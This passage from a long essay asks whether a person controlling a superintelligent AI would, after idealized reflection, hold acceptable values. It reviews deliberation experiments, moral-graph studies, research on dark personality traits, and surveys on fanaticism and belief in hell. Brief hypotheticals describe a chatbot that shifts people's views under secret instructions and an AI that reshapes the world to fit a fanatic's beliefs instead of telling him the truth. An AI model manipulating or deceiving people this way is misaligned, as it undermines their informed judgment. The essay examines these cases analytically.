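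Since the chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale, it would tend to make people agree. With the opposite instructions, it might have made them disagree more. Agreement produced this way wouldn't show that people's idealized values are the same, because few people would endorse having their views changed by a chatbot following secret instructions.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which people received advice from ChatGPT about whether to sacrifice one life to save five. The advice influenced their judgments even when it came without an argument. This is another reason for caution, because people who change their minds after such advice may be deferring to it rather than reflecting on good reasons.

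AI can also help people who disagree write something they can all accept. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a model that drafted a joint statement from the opinions of everyone in a small group, then revised it in response to their criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterward. This is encouraging for politics, but a joint statement may only be a compromise, and a controller doesn't need to compromise.

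### Asking people which values are wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) came closer to studying reflection on values. They recruited 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might put to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion, and told GPT-4 what they thought the chatbot should pay attention to in its answer. Participants then answered follow-up questions from GPT-4 until it could describe something they cared about for its own sake.

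GPT-4 then wrote stories in which an imaginary person moved from one participant's value to another's. Other participants said whether that person had become wiser. The person counted as wiser if the new value showed what was really important about the old one, or balanced it with something else that mattered, so that the person no longer needed the old one in that situation.

When most participants judged one value wiser than another, the researchers drew an arrow between them. This produced a "moral graph" with 85 values and 100 arrows. The graph had only one small loop, a loop being a case where, for example, A is judged wiser than B, B wiser than C, and C wiser than A. If participants had disagreed at random, many of the arrows would probably have formed loops. About 89% of participants thought their own value's place in the graph was fair, even if others had judged another value wiser.

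This is better evidence for convergence than the deliberative polls, because it concerns values and because people with different politics mostly agreed about which changes were improvements. But there are several reasons to doubt that it would extend to a controller's idealized values.

- **The stories argued for the change.** GPT-4 first worked out what two values had in common and what the second made clearer, and then wrote a story to match. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's own biases could have influenced people. A stricter test would give other participants an equally persuasive story about someone moving in the opposite direction.
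- **The values were about giving advice.** One participant wanted the chatbot to encourage the girl to make her own choice. Another wanted it to help her find people with more life experience. A chatbot can do both, and neither value settles whether abortion is wrong.
- **The interview set slogans aside.** Someone who began with "abortion is murder" had to describe what they pay attention to in their own choices. This may have uncovered what they cared about most, as the large majority who felt well represented suggests. It may also have left out the belief that divided them from everyone else.
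- **Nobody had to change.** Participants judged imaginary people, and agreeing that someone else has become wiser is easier than giving up a value of your own.

The ranking also depended on how the researchers counted. They let support pass along the arrows, so that if D is wiser than A and A is wiser than B, D gains from both judgments. Under this rule, "informed autonomy", the value mentioned most often by people who had considered or had an abortion, rose toward the top as more people took part. When the researchers counted only direct votes, it slipped slightly. People who agree about every arrow could still disagree about which counting rule to use.

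The three researchers have since extended the idea with a larger group in *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which proposes using richer descriptions of values to align institutions as well as AI systems.

### Simulating reflection with a language model

Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligent AI could one day add new values to the graph, along with reasons that people could check. A more ambitious idea is to leave people out of the process. For example, someone could give a language model everything Putin has said and written, then ask it what he would want after reflecting for a thousand years with perfect information.

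The answer would probably be fluent and plausible, but it would be weak evidence about Putin. A model can learn to imitate the way he talks from many examples, but nobody has ever reflected for a thousand years, so the model would have to base the result on what people have written about wisdom and on how its developers trained it to behave. Companies mostly train their models to be considerate, so a simulated tyrant could turn out kind even if the real one would not.

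Models may have moral leanings of their own. *MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2026) found that they favor certain ethical theories, including Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's deontology, possibly as a side effect of training. It also found that a model's performance in mathematics, coding and science didn't predict how well it reasoned about morality. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily a better guide to where someone's moral reflection would lead.

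These leanings could produce convergence by themselves. If a language model simulates a Catholic, a communist and a libertarian, and nudges each of them at every step toward the moral theory it leans toward, the three will end up agreeing. In the random-walk model, this would be a shared pull from the simulator, not from the people. Running the same simulation on several companies' models would expose some of this, since different answers couldn't all be right about the same person. But the answers might match because the companies had trained their models on similar text.

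Researchers could also check simulations against real changes of mind by giving a model each participant's answers from before a deliberative poll and having it predict their answers afterward. Accurate predictions would be good evidence that the model could simulate a weekend of reflection, but the errors in each step could still add up over a simulated thousand years.

### Direction and limit

The experiments show that information and discussion can bring people closer together, and that the direction depends on who is in the room and what the AI is trying to do. How close people would eventually get is another matter. Suppose the participants in America in One Room had kept what they learned and met for more weekends. Here are two ways to continue the average party gap, where n is the number of weekends:

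g(n) = 3.9 × 0.77ⁿ

g(n) = 2.8 + 1.1 × 0.18ⁿ

Both formulas start with a gap of 3.9 and give a gap of about 3.0 after one weekend, as in Dallas. Under the first, everyone is pulled toward the same position, so the gap shrinks to 0.3 after ten weekends and eventually to almost nothing. Under the second, people keep positions of their own, and the gap never falls below 2.8. Data from one weekend can't distinguish the formulas, but a second weekend might, because the gap would then be 2.3 under the first formula and 2.8 under the second.

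The second formula may be closer to the truth if people settle their disagreements about means first, leaving those about ends. Even the first formula would predict only that Democrats and Republicans come to agree about immigration and health care, where both sides want many of the same things. To measure what matters for a controller, pollsters would have to ask participants what they would do with a galaxy once everyone was healthy, rich and safe, and then see whether a weekend of argument brought their answers closer together.

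## Whether dark traits would survive reflection

Most participants in deliberation experiments start out caring at least a little about others, but a controller may not. Psychologists call several kinds of selfishness and cruelty "dark traits", and the most relevant here are psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and sadism. After reflecting for a very long time with an AI's help, someone with these traits might come to care about other people, or might only get better at exploiting them.

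### What the traits have in common

People high in psychopathy are impulsive and show little empathy or remorse, while people high in Machiavellianism tend to manipulate and exploit others, according to *Codevelopment of the dark triad and depressiveness from emerging adulthood to midlife* (Braig, Gonzalez Avilés and Neyer, 2024). Narcissists feel superior and see themselves in grand terms. Sadists enjoy other people's suffering. Everyone has some score on each trait, so a psychopath is just someone who scores above a cut-off researchers chose.

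The dark traits overlap a great deal. *Reimagining Malevolence* describes a long debate about whether Machiavellianism differs from psychopathy, and reports that attempts to separate sadism from psychopathy have mostly failed. Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler (2018), in *The dark core of personality*, attribute the overlap to a single tendency behind all the traits, which they call the Dark Factor of Personality, or D. People with a high D pursue their own interests while ignoring, accepting or deliberately causing harm to others. The full definition, quoted in *Age & Gender Differences in Socially Aversive Personality Traits*, adds that they have "beliefs that serve as justifications".

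D can take different forms. According to *Dark Factor of Personality*, a later article on the theory, people high in psychopathy may hardly notice that they are hurting anyone, Machiavellian people may notice but not care, and sadists may find the harm itself rewarding.

So D includes both a motive and some beliefs, and reflection might affect them differently. A simple way to write the motive is

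U = s + λo

where s is how well things go for her, o is how well they go for other people, and λ is how much she cares about them. Suppose she owns a mine that is worth 10 to her and costs the miners 50. She will close it only if λ is greater than 0.2. If she wrongly thought the mine cost them just 5, she would need a λ greater than 2. Learning the truth would therefore change what she does if λ is 0.5, but not if it is 0.1. If λ is zero, no discovery about the miners would make a difference, and if it is negative, their misery is a reason to keep the mine open.

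An AI could correct her beliefs about s and o, but it is much less clear what discovery would change λ. The best candidate is the discovery that her justifications are false. Moshagen and Hilbig write that high-D people see the harm they do as justified in one way or another. Perhaps she thinks the miners are lazy and deserve no better. If she stopped caring about them because she believed this, she might start again once she learned it was false. But if she believed it because it suited her, she would lose an excuse and still not care about them.

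Hilbig et al. (2022) found that D alone is enough to represent the social preferences in dark traits (how people weigh their own gains against other people's). This suggests that a low λ is central to what the traits share, but the finding doesn't show whether false beliefs help keep λ low.

### How common and how lasting the traits are

Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, combined 15 studies covering 11,497 adults in total and estimated that 4.5% of people have psychopathy. With the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which most researchers treat as the standard test, the estimate was only 1.2%. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* mentions studies of particular groups that reported rates of 6%, 12% and 21%.

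The figures vary so much partly because researchers define psychopathy differently. Some require a score of 30 out of 40 on the checklist, some require high answers to half the items on a questionnaire, and some use a statistical program to sort people into groups. Psychopathy is a matter of degree, so the count depends on where researchers set the cut-off. The checklist also comes from research on prisoners and gives points for juvenile delinquency and revoked parole, so a callous politician who had never been arrested might not score high. Comparable figures are even harder to give for Machiavellianism and everyday sadism, which have no standard cut-off.

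These percentages don't measure how many people would make terrible controllers, because someone could fall well below the cut-off for psychopathy and still have a λ close to zero for strangers.

Twin studies suggest that genes matter for all these traits, though the estimates range widely.

| What researchers measured | Who took part | Heritability |
|---|---|---|
| Callous and unemotional traits | 7-year-old twins | 67% |
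| Three dimensions of psychopathy | 1,912 Swedish adolescents | 33–53% |
| Grandiosity | 304 pairs of twins in Beijing | 23% |
| Entitlement | The same 304 pairs | 35% |

The first figure comes from a summary of earlier research in *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins*, the second from NEJM Clinician, and the last two from Luo, Cai and Song (2014), in *A Behavioral Genetic Study of Intrapersonal and Interpersonal Dimensions of Narcissism*. The summary of earlier research also says that growing up in the same home has little or no effect on psychopathic traits in adolescents and adults. Machiavellianism seems to be different. *Beyond the Big Five* found that the environment siblings share did affect it, so perhaps people partly learn at home to manipulate others.

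A highly heritable trait can still be correctable, as short-sightedness is. *Behavioral Genetic Study of the Dark Triad of Personality and Moral Development*, which covered 236 pairs of twins, found that genes helped explain who relied on the lowest forms of moral reasoning but not who used the highest. Perhaps almost anyone can learn to reason from moral principles, but that would be only mildly reassuring, since people can learn to reason well about morality without caring about it.

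Dark traits fade a little with age. Braig and colleagues followed 5,127 Germans aged 22 to 46 for four years, though only 29% of them answered all three surveys. On average, Machiavellianism and psychopathy declined very slightly, and narcissism didn't decline. Average Machiavellianism fell from 1.76 to 1.71 on a five-point scale, less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

Orth, Krauss and Back combined data on narcissism from 37,247 people. Antagonistic narcissism, the kind that involves putting others down, fell by 0.41 standard deviations between the ages of 8 and 77. At that rate, someone who started two standard deviations above the average would need more than 300 years to fall to where the average person began. People also mostly kept their positions relative to one another, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 over an average of 11 years.

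A controller might not mature at all, even if she had 300 years. People become nicer in adulthood, possibly because they start families and jobs in which others depend on them. Someone whose AI does all the work, and whom nobody can leave or dismiss, would have little need to become more considerate.

### Whether people high in psychopathy know what is wrong

If people high in psychopathy behave badly because they misunderstand morality, an AI could teach them, but it could do much less if they understand morality and don't care about it.

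Early evidence suggested that psychopaths misunderstand why hurting people is wrong. Children as young as three know that a teacher's permission makes it fine to talk in class but not to hit someone. In a small study by the psychologist James Blair, psychopathic offenders didn't draw this distinction reliably. Neil Levy (2014) explains in *Psychopaths and blame* that they tended to say that breaking any rule was unacceptable, even with permission. On one popular account, they don't feel for victims, so they fail to see that suffering is a reason against hitting people even when no authority forbids it.

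But someone in prison has a motive to condemn everything. Aharoni and colleagues, in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs* (2012), gave 109 offenders a version of the task that was harder to answer strategically. Offenders' total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they performed, but some individual components of psychopathy did, as did IQ.

In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser compared 14 psychopathic offenders with 23 other offenders and 35 men who had committed no crime. They asked whether each man would carry out the harmful act in 21 dilemmas, including the runaway trolley. All three groups were less willing to harm someone with their own hands than by pulling a switch, and their answers didn't differ reliably.

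The title claims more than data from 14 people can prove. The true difference between the psychopathic offenders and the men without convictions would have had to be almost 0.9 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Asking a man whether he *would* do something is also different from asking him whether it is wrong. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* treats the two questions separately and finds a link with psychopathy only for choices.

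Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, combined 23 studies of 4,376 people. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment was only 0.14, and in the unpublished studies it was 0.03. Larsen, a critic of how courts use the idea of psychopathy, takes this as one reason to doubt that psychopaths profoundly lack moral values.

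In scoring the dilemmas behind that average, Marshall and colleagues followed the usual practice of counting a willingness to sacrifice one person to save several as unusual. This is a problem because a conscientious utilitarian would then look slightly psychopathic. In a separate analysis of what people consider morally relevant, those higher in psychopathy cared less about harm (correlation −0.26) and fairness (−0.17), but not reliably less about loyalty.

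Someone might push the man off the footbridge because she wants to save five lives, because she doesn't mind breaking the rule against killing, or because she tends to act instead of standing by. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research using a newer method, explains how to tell these reasons apart. Researchers vary the dilemmas so that the benefits of acting sometimes outweigh the harms and sometimes don't, and so that a moral rule sometimes forbids acting and sometimes requires it. They can then estimate how much a person's answers depend on the consequences, the rules, and a general reluctance to act.

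People higher in psychopathy were less sensitive to consequences (a correlation of −0.15), less reluctant to act (−0.16), and less sensitive to moral rules (−0.45). Older studies probably missed much of this because the effects partly cancel out. Caring less about moral rules makes someone more likely to push one man to his death to save five others, but caring less about the five lives makes them less likely to.

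A correlation of −0.45 is large for personality research but allows many exceptions. Someone two standard deviations above average in psychopathy would typically be about 0.9 standard deviations below average in sensitivity to moral rules, and about 18% of all people score lower than that.

One of the studies in the review also tested whether psychopathic people misunderstand morality. Some participants said whether they found an action acceptable, and others whether society would. If people high in psychopathy didn't know the rules, their answers should have been equally unusual in both groups. If they knew the rules and rejected them, their answers should have been unusual only when they gave their own opinions. For moral rules, both explanations were partly right. People high in psychopathy were somewhat worse at saying what society would accept, and their own standards were also different.

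This suggests that Cima and colleagues' slogan is too simple, but it doesn't make reflection much more promising. It is easy to teach a controller what society thinks, but doing so would change her behavior only if she wanted society's approval or already agreed with its standards.

Other tests might reveal a deeper misunderstanding. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that people can solve standard dilemmas using abstract principles, without responding to anyone's distress. When its researchers asked separately about physical harm and emotional distress, psychopathy did affect people's judgments. Young offenders with psychopathic traits also reason about morality in more unusual ways than adults do, according to SPSP's *Do Juvenile Offenders Have Different Morals*. The adults may have matured or learned to give better answers.

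Even the claim that psychopaths lack empathy is in dispute. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster* summarizes a 2025 review of 66 studies in which 89% of the 1,672 results showed no significant link between scores on the psychopathy checklist and empathy. Counting significant results is a weak method because small studies usually miss small effects, and the remaining 11% is still about twice what chance would produce. Shukla and Upadhyay (2025), in *Cold hearts and dark minds*, averaged the results of 14 studies and did find that affective empathy, or sharing what others feel, was lowest in people high in psychopathy. It was also lower in Machiavellian people (a correlation of −0.29) and slightly lower in narcissists (−0.13). Narcissists seemed about as good as other people at working out what others feel.

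On balance, people high in psychopathy seem to know most of what others know about right and wrong but give it less weight. In the formula, their estimate of o is fairly accurate and their λ is low. An AI that told them more about other people's suffering would mostly improve that estimate rather than raise λ.

### Whether reasoning can supply a motive

Philosophers disagree about whether a low λ might still be a mistake, and their position on this largely determines what they should expect from a callous person's reflection.

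David Hume thought that we use reason to discover facts and find means to our ends, but that reason alone can't move us to act. On a Humean view, reflection works on the motives a person already has, though it can still change that person a great deal. Bernard Williams, who defended a version of this view, pointed out that deliberation includes imagination as well as calculation. A man who loves his daughter might picture a stranger's daughter vividly enough to start caring about her. But he needs some sympathy to begin with. A Humean would not expect someone who cared about nobody to start caring about others, however long he reflected.

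Kantians think reason can supply a motive by itself. Korsgaard, for example, argues that valuing your own capacity to choose commits you to valuing other people's. Thomas Nagel's argument in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) starts from prudence. You have a reason to prevent a toothache next year even if you feel no desire to do so now, because the person who will have it is as real as you are today. Other people are just as real, so Nagel argues that their pain gives you reasons too, and that seeing this can move you without any prior sympathy. On this view, a psychopath has overlooked these reasons, and a patient AI might help him see them.

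Both sides have used psychopathy as evidence. To a Humean, psychopaths seem to reason well but feel little, and they behave terribly. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett answered that their reasoning is impaired, because they are also careless about their own future. She contrasted them with autistic people who find it hard to tell what others feel but are very conscientious. If she is right, psychopaths lack a proper regard for reasons in general, including reasons to look after themselves. A Humean can reply that someone who has trouble reading feelings may care a great deal about them once he knows what they are.

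Kennett's point gives little reassurance about a controller. Someone who wins and keeps great power probably plans carefully for her own future. If she has done so for forty years and still doesn't care about anyone else, prudence hasn't led her to altruism. Nagel could say she has failed to take a further step, but it isn't obvious that more intelligence or time would make her take it.

There is a little evidence that thinking about reasons makes people more moral. In three studies that *Beyond Trolleyology* describes, British participants became more sensitive to moral rules when asked to think about reasons for their choices, but not when asked to think about their intuitions. Across all the relevant research, though, the correlation between reflection and sensitivity to moral rules is about 0.12, far weaker than the link with psychopathy. Most participants also had ordinary consciences,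 so a Humean would say reflection only reminded them of what they already cared about.

### Whether they would choose to change

An AI might be able to give a callous person a conscience directly, but her idealized values reflect only changes she would endorse. Carlsmith's example of a woman who enjoys imagining a co-worker's failure is an easy case, because she already wishes she didn't. Yudkowsky had in mind a psychopath who would choose to be cured if fully informed, but some people wouldn't choose that even if fully informed.

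Even ordinary people don't seem very eager to become better. Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin (2020), in *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, asked 800 people how much they wanted to change each of their traits. People wanted to change their honesty, compassion and fairness less than their anxiety, sociability or productiveness, even after the researchers accounted for their current self-ratings. Their desire to improve also depended less on how much room for improvement they had when the trait was a moral one. Some may reasonably have thought they were moral enough, but narcissists would probably think this about themselves even without good reason.

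People may also feel that a change in their moral character would make them someone else. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, asked healthy young people which abilities they would take a drug to improve. They were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were, and better memory appealed to far more of them than greater kindness or empathy. They were less reluctant when an advertisement said the drug would let them be who they really were. An AI could use the same approach with a callous controller, but if it persuaded her by flattering her about her true self, she might not have endorsed the change in the sense that matters.

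People who try to become nicer sometimes succeed. In *Lighten the Darkness* (2023), the psychologist Nathan Hudson reports a trial in which exercises intended to make students more agreeable also lowered their scores on dark traits. More serious cases may improve too. According to Palo Alto University's summary, many reviews have found that psychopathic offenders benefit from rehabilitation about as much as others do, and the old belief that nothing helps them is mostly clinical folklore.

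Hudson's result suggests that dark traits can change, but it is weaker evidence that a controller would change hers. People who agree to months of exercises are probably more willing to change than most. Very high scores are also rare in ordinary samples; Braig and colleagues' participants averaged about 1.8 out of 5. So trials like this mostly show that cooperative people with mildly dark traits can become slightly nicer, at least by their own account. Offenders in treatment may want to get out of prison, but a controller whom nobody could imprison would not have that incentive.

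Suppose a controller has a λ of zero, meaning she doesn't care about other people, and considers raising it to 1. After the change, she would give most of the universe's resources to others. Their benefit gives her no reason to make the change now, so she would need a reason based on something she already values.

She might have a reason to change. Braig and colleagues found that people with darker traits tended to be slightly more depressed (correlations of about 0.15 to 0.17), and that when their dark traits declined, their depressiveness tended to decline too. She might also be lonely, or curious about what other people get out of love. If she had a whole universe, she could give nearly all of it away and still have everything she wanted for herself, so even mild curiosity might be reason enough. But if she is unhappy because other people dislike her, an AI could surround her with people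 who don't, and she would no longer need to change.

### Indifference, cruelty and vanity

How likely reflection is to help also depends on which dark trait a controller has, even though people with one often have others.

Machiavellianism is probably the least worrying dark trait in itself, because someone with a very powerful AI has little need to manipulate anyone. But she may have become manipulative because she never cared much about the people she used, and no longer needing to manipulate them wouldn't make her care.

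A psychopathic controller's indifference could keep her idealized values from matching humanity's, but few people are equally indifferent to everyone. If she has a λ near zero for strangers but loves a brother or even a dog, reflection might extend her concern a long way from there, through the kind of imagination Williams describes. If she loves nobody, only the Kantian argument offers much hope, and it would have to motivate her as well as convince her.

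Better information could lead a sadist to do more harm. Learning that fish feel pain gives a kind person a reason to stop hurting them, but it gives a sadist who had ignored fish a reason to start. Imagining suffering vividly, which helps sympathy grow, could also add to his pleasure. The best hope is that his cruelty serves some other purpose. *The Nomological Network of the Short Dark Tetrad Scale (SD4)*, a study of a questionnaire for the four dark traits, cites research that treats sadistic aggression as a way to feel dominant. If that is all a sadist wants, he might see that he already dominates everything and lose interest in hurting people. But if he enjoys suffering for its own sake and is content to, he has made no obvious mistake for reflection to correct. How much suffering he causes then depends on whether his appetite for it grows with his resources.

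Of the dark traits, narcissism involves the most error. Braig and colleagues measured it partly by whether people think they deserve to be seen as great, and an honest AI could tell a narcissist a good deal about whether he deserves it. But he may not want to hear it. According to Braig and colleagues, narcissists maintain a grand view of themselves by promoting themselves and by belittling anyone who threatens to outshine them. An AI that listed his failings would be such a threat, and he could replace it with one that praised him.

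Power would also make some of his grandiose beliefs true. If he wrongly thought he was the most important person in the world, he would become right once he controlled it. He could still be wrong to think this entitled him to anything, but he would have to ask the AI to find out, and he may have stopped asking it such questions years before.

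## Whether religious and ideological commitments would survive reflection

A controller doesn't need dark traits to do terrible things. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, David Althaus and Clare Harris point out that many fanatics commit atrocities out of sincere moral conviction. Some willingly die for their cause, which a purely selfish person wouldn't do. Someone like this may care deeply about other people and still believe that some of them should burn in hell.

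### Three ways to believe in hell

Suppose a controller believes that wicked people deserve to suffer forever. She may have concluded this from her beliefs that God exists, is perfectly just, and has said that the wicked go to hell. If she learned that there is no God, or that God forgives everyone, her conclusion would lose its support. Her commitment is factual because it rests on these beliefs, and idealization should correct it if they are mistaken.

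She may instead have a terminal commitment. Perhaps she first accepted hell because her church taught it, but after decades of picturing a just world as one in which the wicked suffer, she now wants that world for its own sake. Learning that she was wrong about God wouldn't change this. Other discoveries still might, because she wants people to get what they deserve. Althaus and Harris believe that nobody ultimately deserves anything, because nobody has the kind of free will that deserving requires. If she came to agree, she would have to give up her wish or admit that it had never depended on what people deserve.

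She may also follow a rule against doubting. If she thinks it is a sin to question God's word, she will treat evidence against hell as a temptation to resist. The definition of idealized values requires both greater knowledge and reflection she endorses, and these conflict if she doesn't endorse learning anything that would weaken her faith. The definition doesn't specify which should take priority. If an AI put knowledge first, it would work out what she would want as an unbeliever, and she would say those were someone else's values. If it put endorsement first, it might leave her belief in hell unchanged.

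Many believers probably hold the doctrine in more than one of these ways, so they could keep it even if they stopped accepting the factual claims that first supported it.

### Whether the wish for hell would outlive God

In the discussion of *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka guesses that hardly anyone with an intact mind would choose to keep a false belief that made a big difference to the future. He says true beliefs are extremely useful and people know it. He accepts that someone can absorb a doctrine so deeply that they rebuild their whole way of judging evidence around it. But he thinks it would take a very strong commitment to keep believing in hell while knowing everything about the world, and he thinks almost no one in power is that committed.

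Ruthenis replies that Habryka seems to assume the zealot wants people in hell because God wants it. If hell has become part of the zealot's picture of a just world, the wish could survive the discovery that there is no God. Ruthenis thinks the same may be true of secular hatred. Someone who hates a group might want a world without them, or might find it more fitting for them to exist and suffer.

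Another participant doubts that a controller would have to give up the idea of a god, since a very powerful AI would in effect make her one. If she used to think it was fine for a god to send people to hell, her new position gives her no reason to change her mind.

Habryka's point that true beliefs help people get what they want is also weaker for a controller than for most people, because her AI could keep track of the facts for her while she kept her faith. Althaus and Harris describe something similar in fanatical regimes, which have often allowed clear thinking about weapons and strategy while enforcing dogma elsewhere, as the Soviet Union did when it built nuclear weapons.

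Ruthenis's argument has a gap too, because a wish for punishment can be conditional. Most people who want murderers punished don't want more murders so that more people can be punished. A controller might likewise want any wicked people to suffer without wanting there to be any, and her AI could create a future in which nobody does wrong. Ruthenis considers this possibility but isn't sure it would satisfy zealots. Such a future also wouldn't help people alive now whom the controller considers wicked. And if she thinks unbelief is wicked, she would be satisfied only if everyone in the future shared her religion.

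### Why fanatics might resist idealization

Althaus and Harris define ideological fanaticism by three features that reinforce one another. Fanatics are absolutely certain about facts and morals, they divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and they will use any means necessary, including brutal violence. Each feature is a matter of degree. A "Bayesian Nazi" who thought Nazi beliefs were only probably true could still change his mind. Strong convictions alone don't make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King had them, but he was open to evidence and opposed to violence.

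In their view, fanatics and people with dark traits are unusual because they often value other people's suffering for its own sake, and may still do so on reflection. Althaus had earlier written that some fanatics might decide that giving up their beliefs was the greatest possible evil, and instead use AI to make reality fit them. He quotes the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, who expects some people to want an AI that promotes their religion, "not to help me question it or revise it or make it better".

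In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to commit murder but also wishes he hated nobody, so idealization would make him kinder. But Althaus and Harris point out that a fanatic may wish he were more devout and less troubled by doubt. Idealizing him could make him more fanatical.

They imagine the leader of a theocratic state who gets control of a superintelligent AI in 2040, after overseeing the torture and execution of thousands of people. To accept that his religion was false, he would have to see his life's work as a series of pointless atrocities and admit that his enemies had mostly been right. They suggest that an AI acting in his best interests might spare him this and reshape the world to match his beliefs.

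This example is less convincing as an argument about idealized values, because what would make him happiest may differ from what he would want if he knew the truth. A man whose wife is deceiving him may be happier not knowing and still want to know. The example does show that a lot could depend on whether the AI's designers told it to serve his happiness or his informed wishes.

Althaus and Harris mention that such people might agree to an honest investigation, since a fanatic who is certain he is right should expect more knowledge to vindicate him. They aren't very hopeful, because fanatics are good at fitting contrary evidence into what they already believe. They are also unconvinced by Yudkowsky's suggestion that terrorists able to build such an AI would have needed to develop enough humility to idealize everyone's values, because terrorists could steal the technology without becoming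 humble.

### How many people want a hell

Althaus and Harris estimate that roughly 500 million to 1 billion people, or 6–12% of humanity, are ideological fanatics. They say their best indicator is support for ideological violence, such as the death penalty for leaving Islam, which surveys suggest about 350 million Muslims favor. But their count of Christian fanatics is also based partly on the 20% of American adults who say God has called Christians to "exercise dominion" over American society. Someone could believe that and still oppose violence and listen to arguments. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of how many people would resist reflection.

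What people say about evidence is more relevant. Habryka suggested a survey to find out whether people would want to go on believing false things, and said that his case would be harder to make if they did. Althaus and Harris cite several surveys that come close:

- About 20% of people in Western societies lean against the view that beliefs should change with the evidence.
- About 30% of Americans say they would side with their religion if it conflicted with science.
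- More than half of people in Iran and over 90% in Pakistan say that religion is always right in such conflicts.

These figures are weaker evidence against Habryka's view than they seem. A woman who says her religion is always right presumably expects the scientists to turn out to be wrong. That is a prediction about the facts, and she hasn't said that she would keep her religion if it were false.

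Althaus and Harris also asked 3,082 adults in six countries whether, if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever. They excluded those who failed attention checks or gave unreliable answers, which left 1,084 participants. They counted someone as seriously in favor only if that person also said that the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever and that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. By that standard, 11–14% of participants in the United States, Britain and Pakistan were in favor, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

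The question comes close to testing Ruthenis's suggestion, since it asks people to suppose there is no hell and say whether they would want one. Most people in China are atheists or agnostics, and Althaus notes that Chinese participants were more likely than Americans to endorse eternal punishment. So people can evidently want a hell without believing that God made one.

The survey doesn't show whether participants would still want hell to exist after reflection, because they answered quickly and had no stake in the result. In Pakistan, 51% agreed with the question about creating hell, but only 10.5% also gave matching answers to the other two questions. Only 13% of the Pakistani sample had passed the checks in the first place. Some participants may have valued hell as a means of deterrence, which would be useless in a world without crime. Althaus and Harris suspect that others were just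 expressing disapproval of evil people.

If a controller did keep the wish, the damage would depend on how many people she condemned. A quarter of participants thought that at least 7% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever. Suppose she applied that figure to every generation and gave everyone else a life as good as B would have chosen. If w is again the number of happy lives that make up for one tormented life, then

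R = 0.93 − 0.07w

and B would prefer an empty universe if w were more than about 13. Some traditions are far harsher. Two sayings attributed to Muhammad put the ratio of the damned to the saved at 100 to 1 or even 1,000 to 1. At 100 to 1, B would prefer an empty universe even if a tormented life counted for only a fiftieth as much as a happy one. But if she punished only people alive today, the number of victims would stay the same however large the future became, as in Habryka's example of Bob on the old Earth.

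### What happens when people lose their faith

People change religion often enough to provide some evidence about which parts of a commitment they lose first. They don't always leave because of an argument. In *Faith in Flux* (2009), the Pew Research Center asked American former Catholics who now had no religion why they had left the Church. About 71% said they had gradually drifted away, and 65% said they had stopped believing its teachings. Respondents could give both reasons, and someone who drifts away may notice only later that she has stopped believing.

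Friends seem to matter at least as much when people join. In the early 1960s, the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark studied a small American group that later became known as the Unification Church. They found that people who joined had usually formed close ties with members, while those who heard the same teachings without forming them seldom became committed. This is a reason for caution about an AI that guides a controller's reflection, because if it became her closest companion, she might adopt its beliefs as a new member adopts his friends' beliefs.

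People who leave a religion don't immediately resemble people who never had one. The psychologist Daryl Van Tongeren and colleagues compared currently religious, formerly religious and never religious people in several countries, and found that the formerly religious often fell between the other two groups. They call this "religious residue". In *Religious Identity and Morality* (2021), they also report residue in people's moral foundations, and evidence that it fades over time.

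Some of the values outlast the belief, which supports Ruthenis, but they also fade, which supports Habryka. They could fade because people make secular friends rather than because they think harder. The fading also occurred in people who had already chosen to leave or drifted out. People with the strictest rules against doubting are probably rare among them, so a fanatic's values may not fade the way a typical former believer's do.

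Research on deradicalization covers more extreme cases. The psychologist John Horgan distinguishes it from disengagement, which means giving up violence without necessarily giving up the beliefs behind it. Many former terrorists have only disengaged. They may have grown tired, quarreled with their leaders or wanted to start a family. A controller who stopped persecuting people for reasons like these might still want them punished, and could have her AI do it.

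Some people's beliefs do soften. In *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists* (2018), David Webber, Arie Kruglanski and colleagues studied former members of the Tamil Tigers, a separatist army that lost Sri Lanka's civil war in 2009. Detainees who went through a full rehabilitation program, which included job training and counseling, became less extreme than those who received very little of it. Webber and colleagues think the program worked partly by giving detainees a new way to feel that their lives mattered.

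If that is right, some fanatics may hold their doctrines mainly because the doctrines make them feel important, and might give them up once they had something better. But the detainees had lost their war, and they had an obvious reason to tell their captors they had changed. A controller would have won, and her victory might convince her that God or history had been on her side.

### If the religion is true

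The examples so far have mostly supposed that full information would count against the controller's religion. A believer can fairly object that this assumes her religion is false. If it is true, people who knew everything would know that, and idealization would spread her religion to the rest of humanity. A secular controller would then have to change their deepest beliefs.

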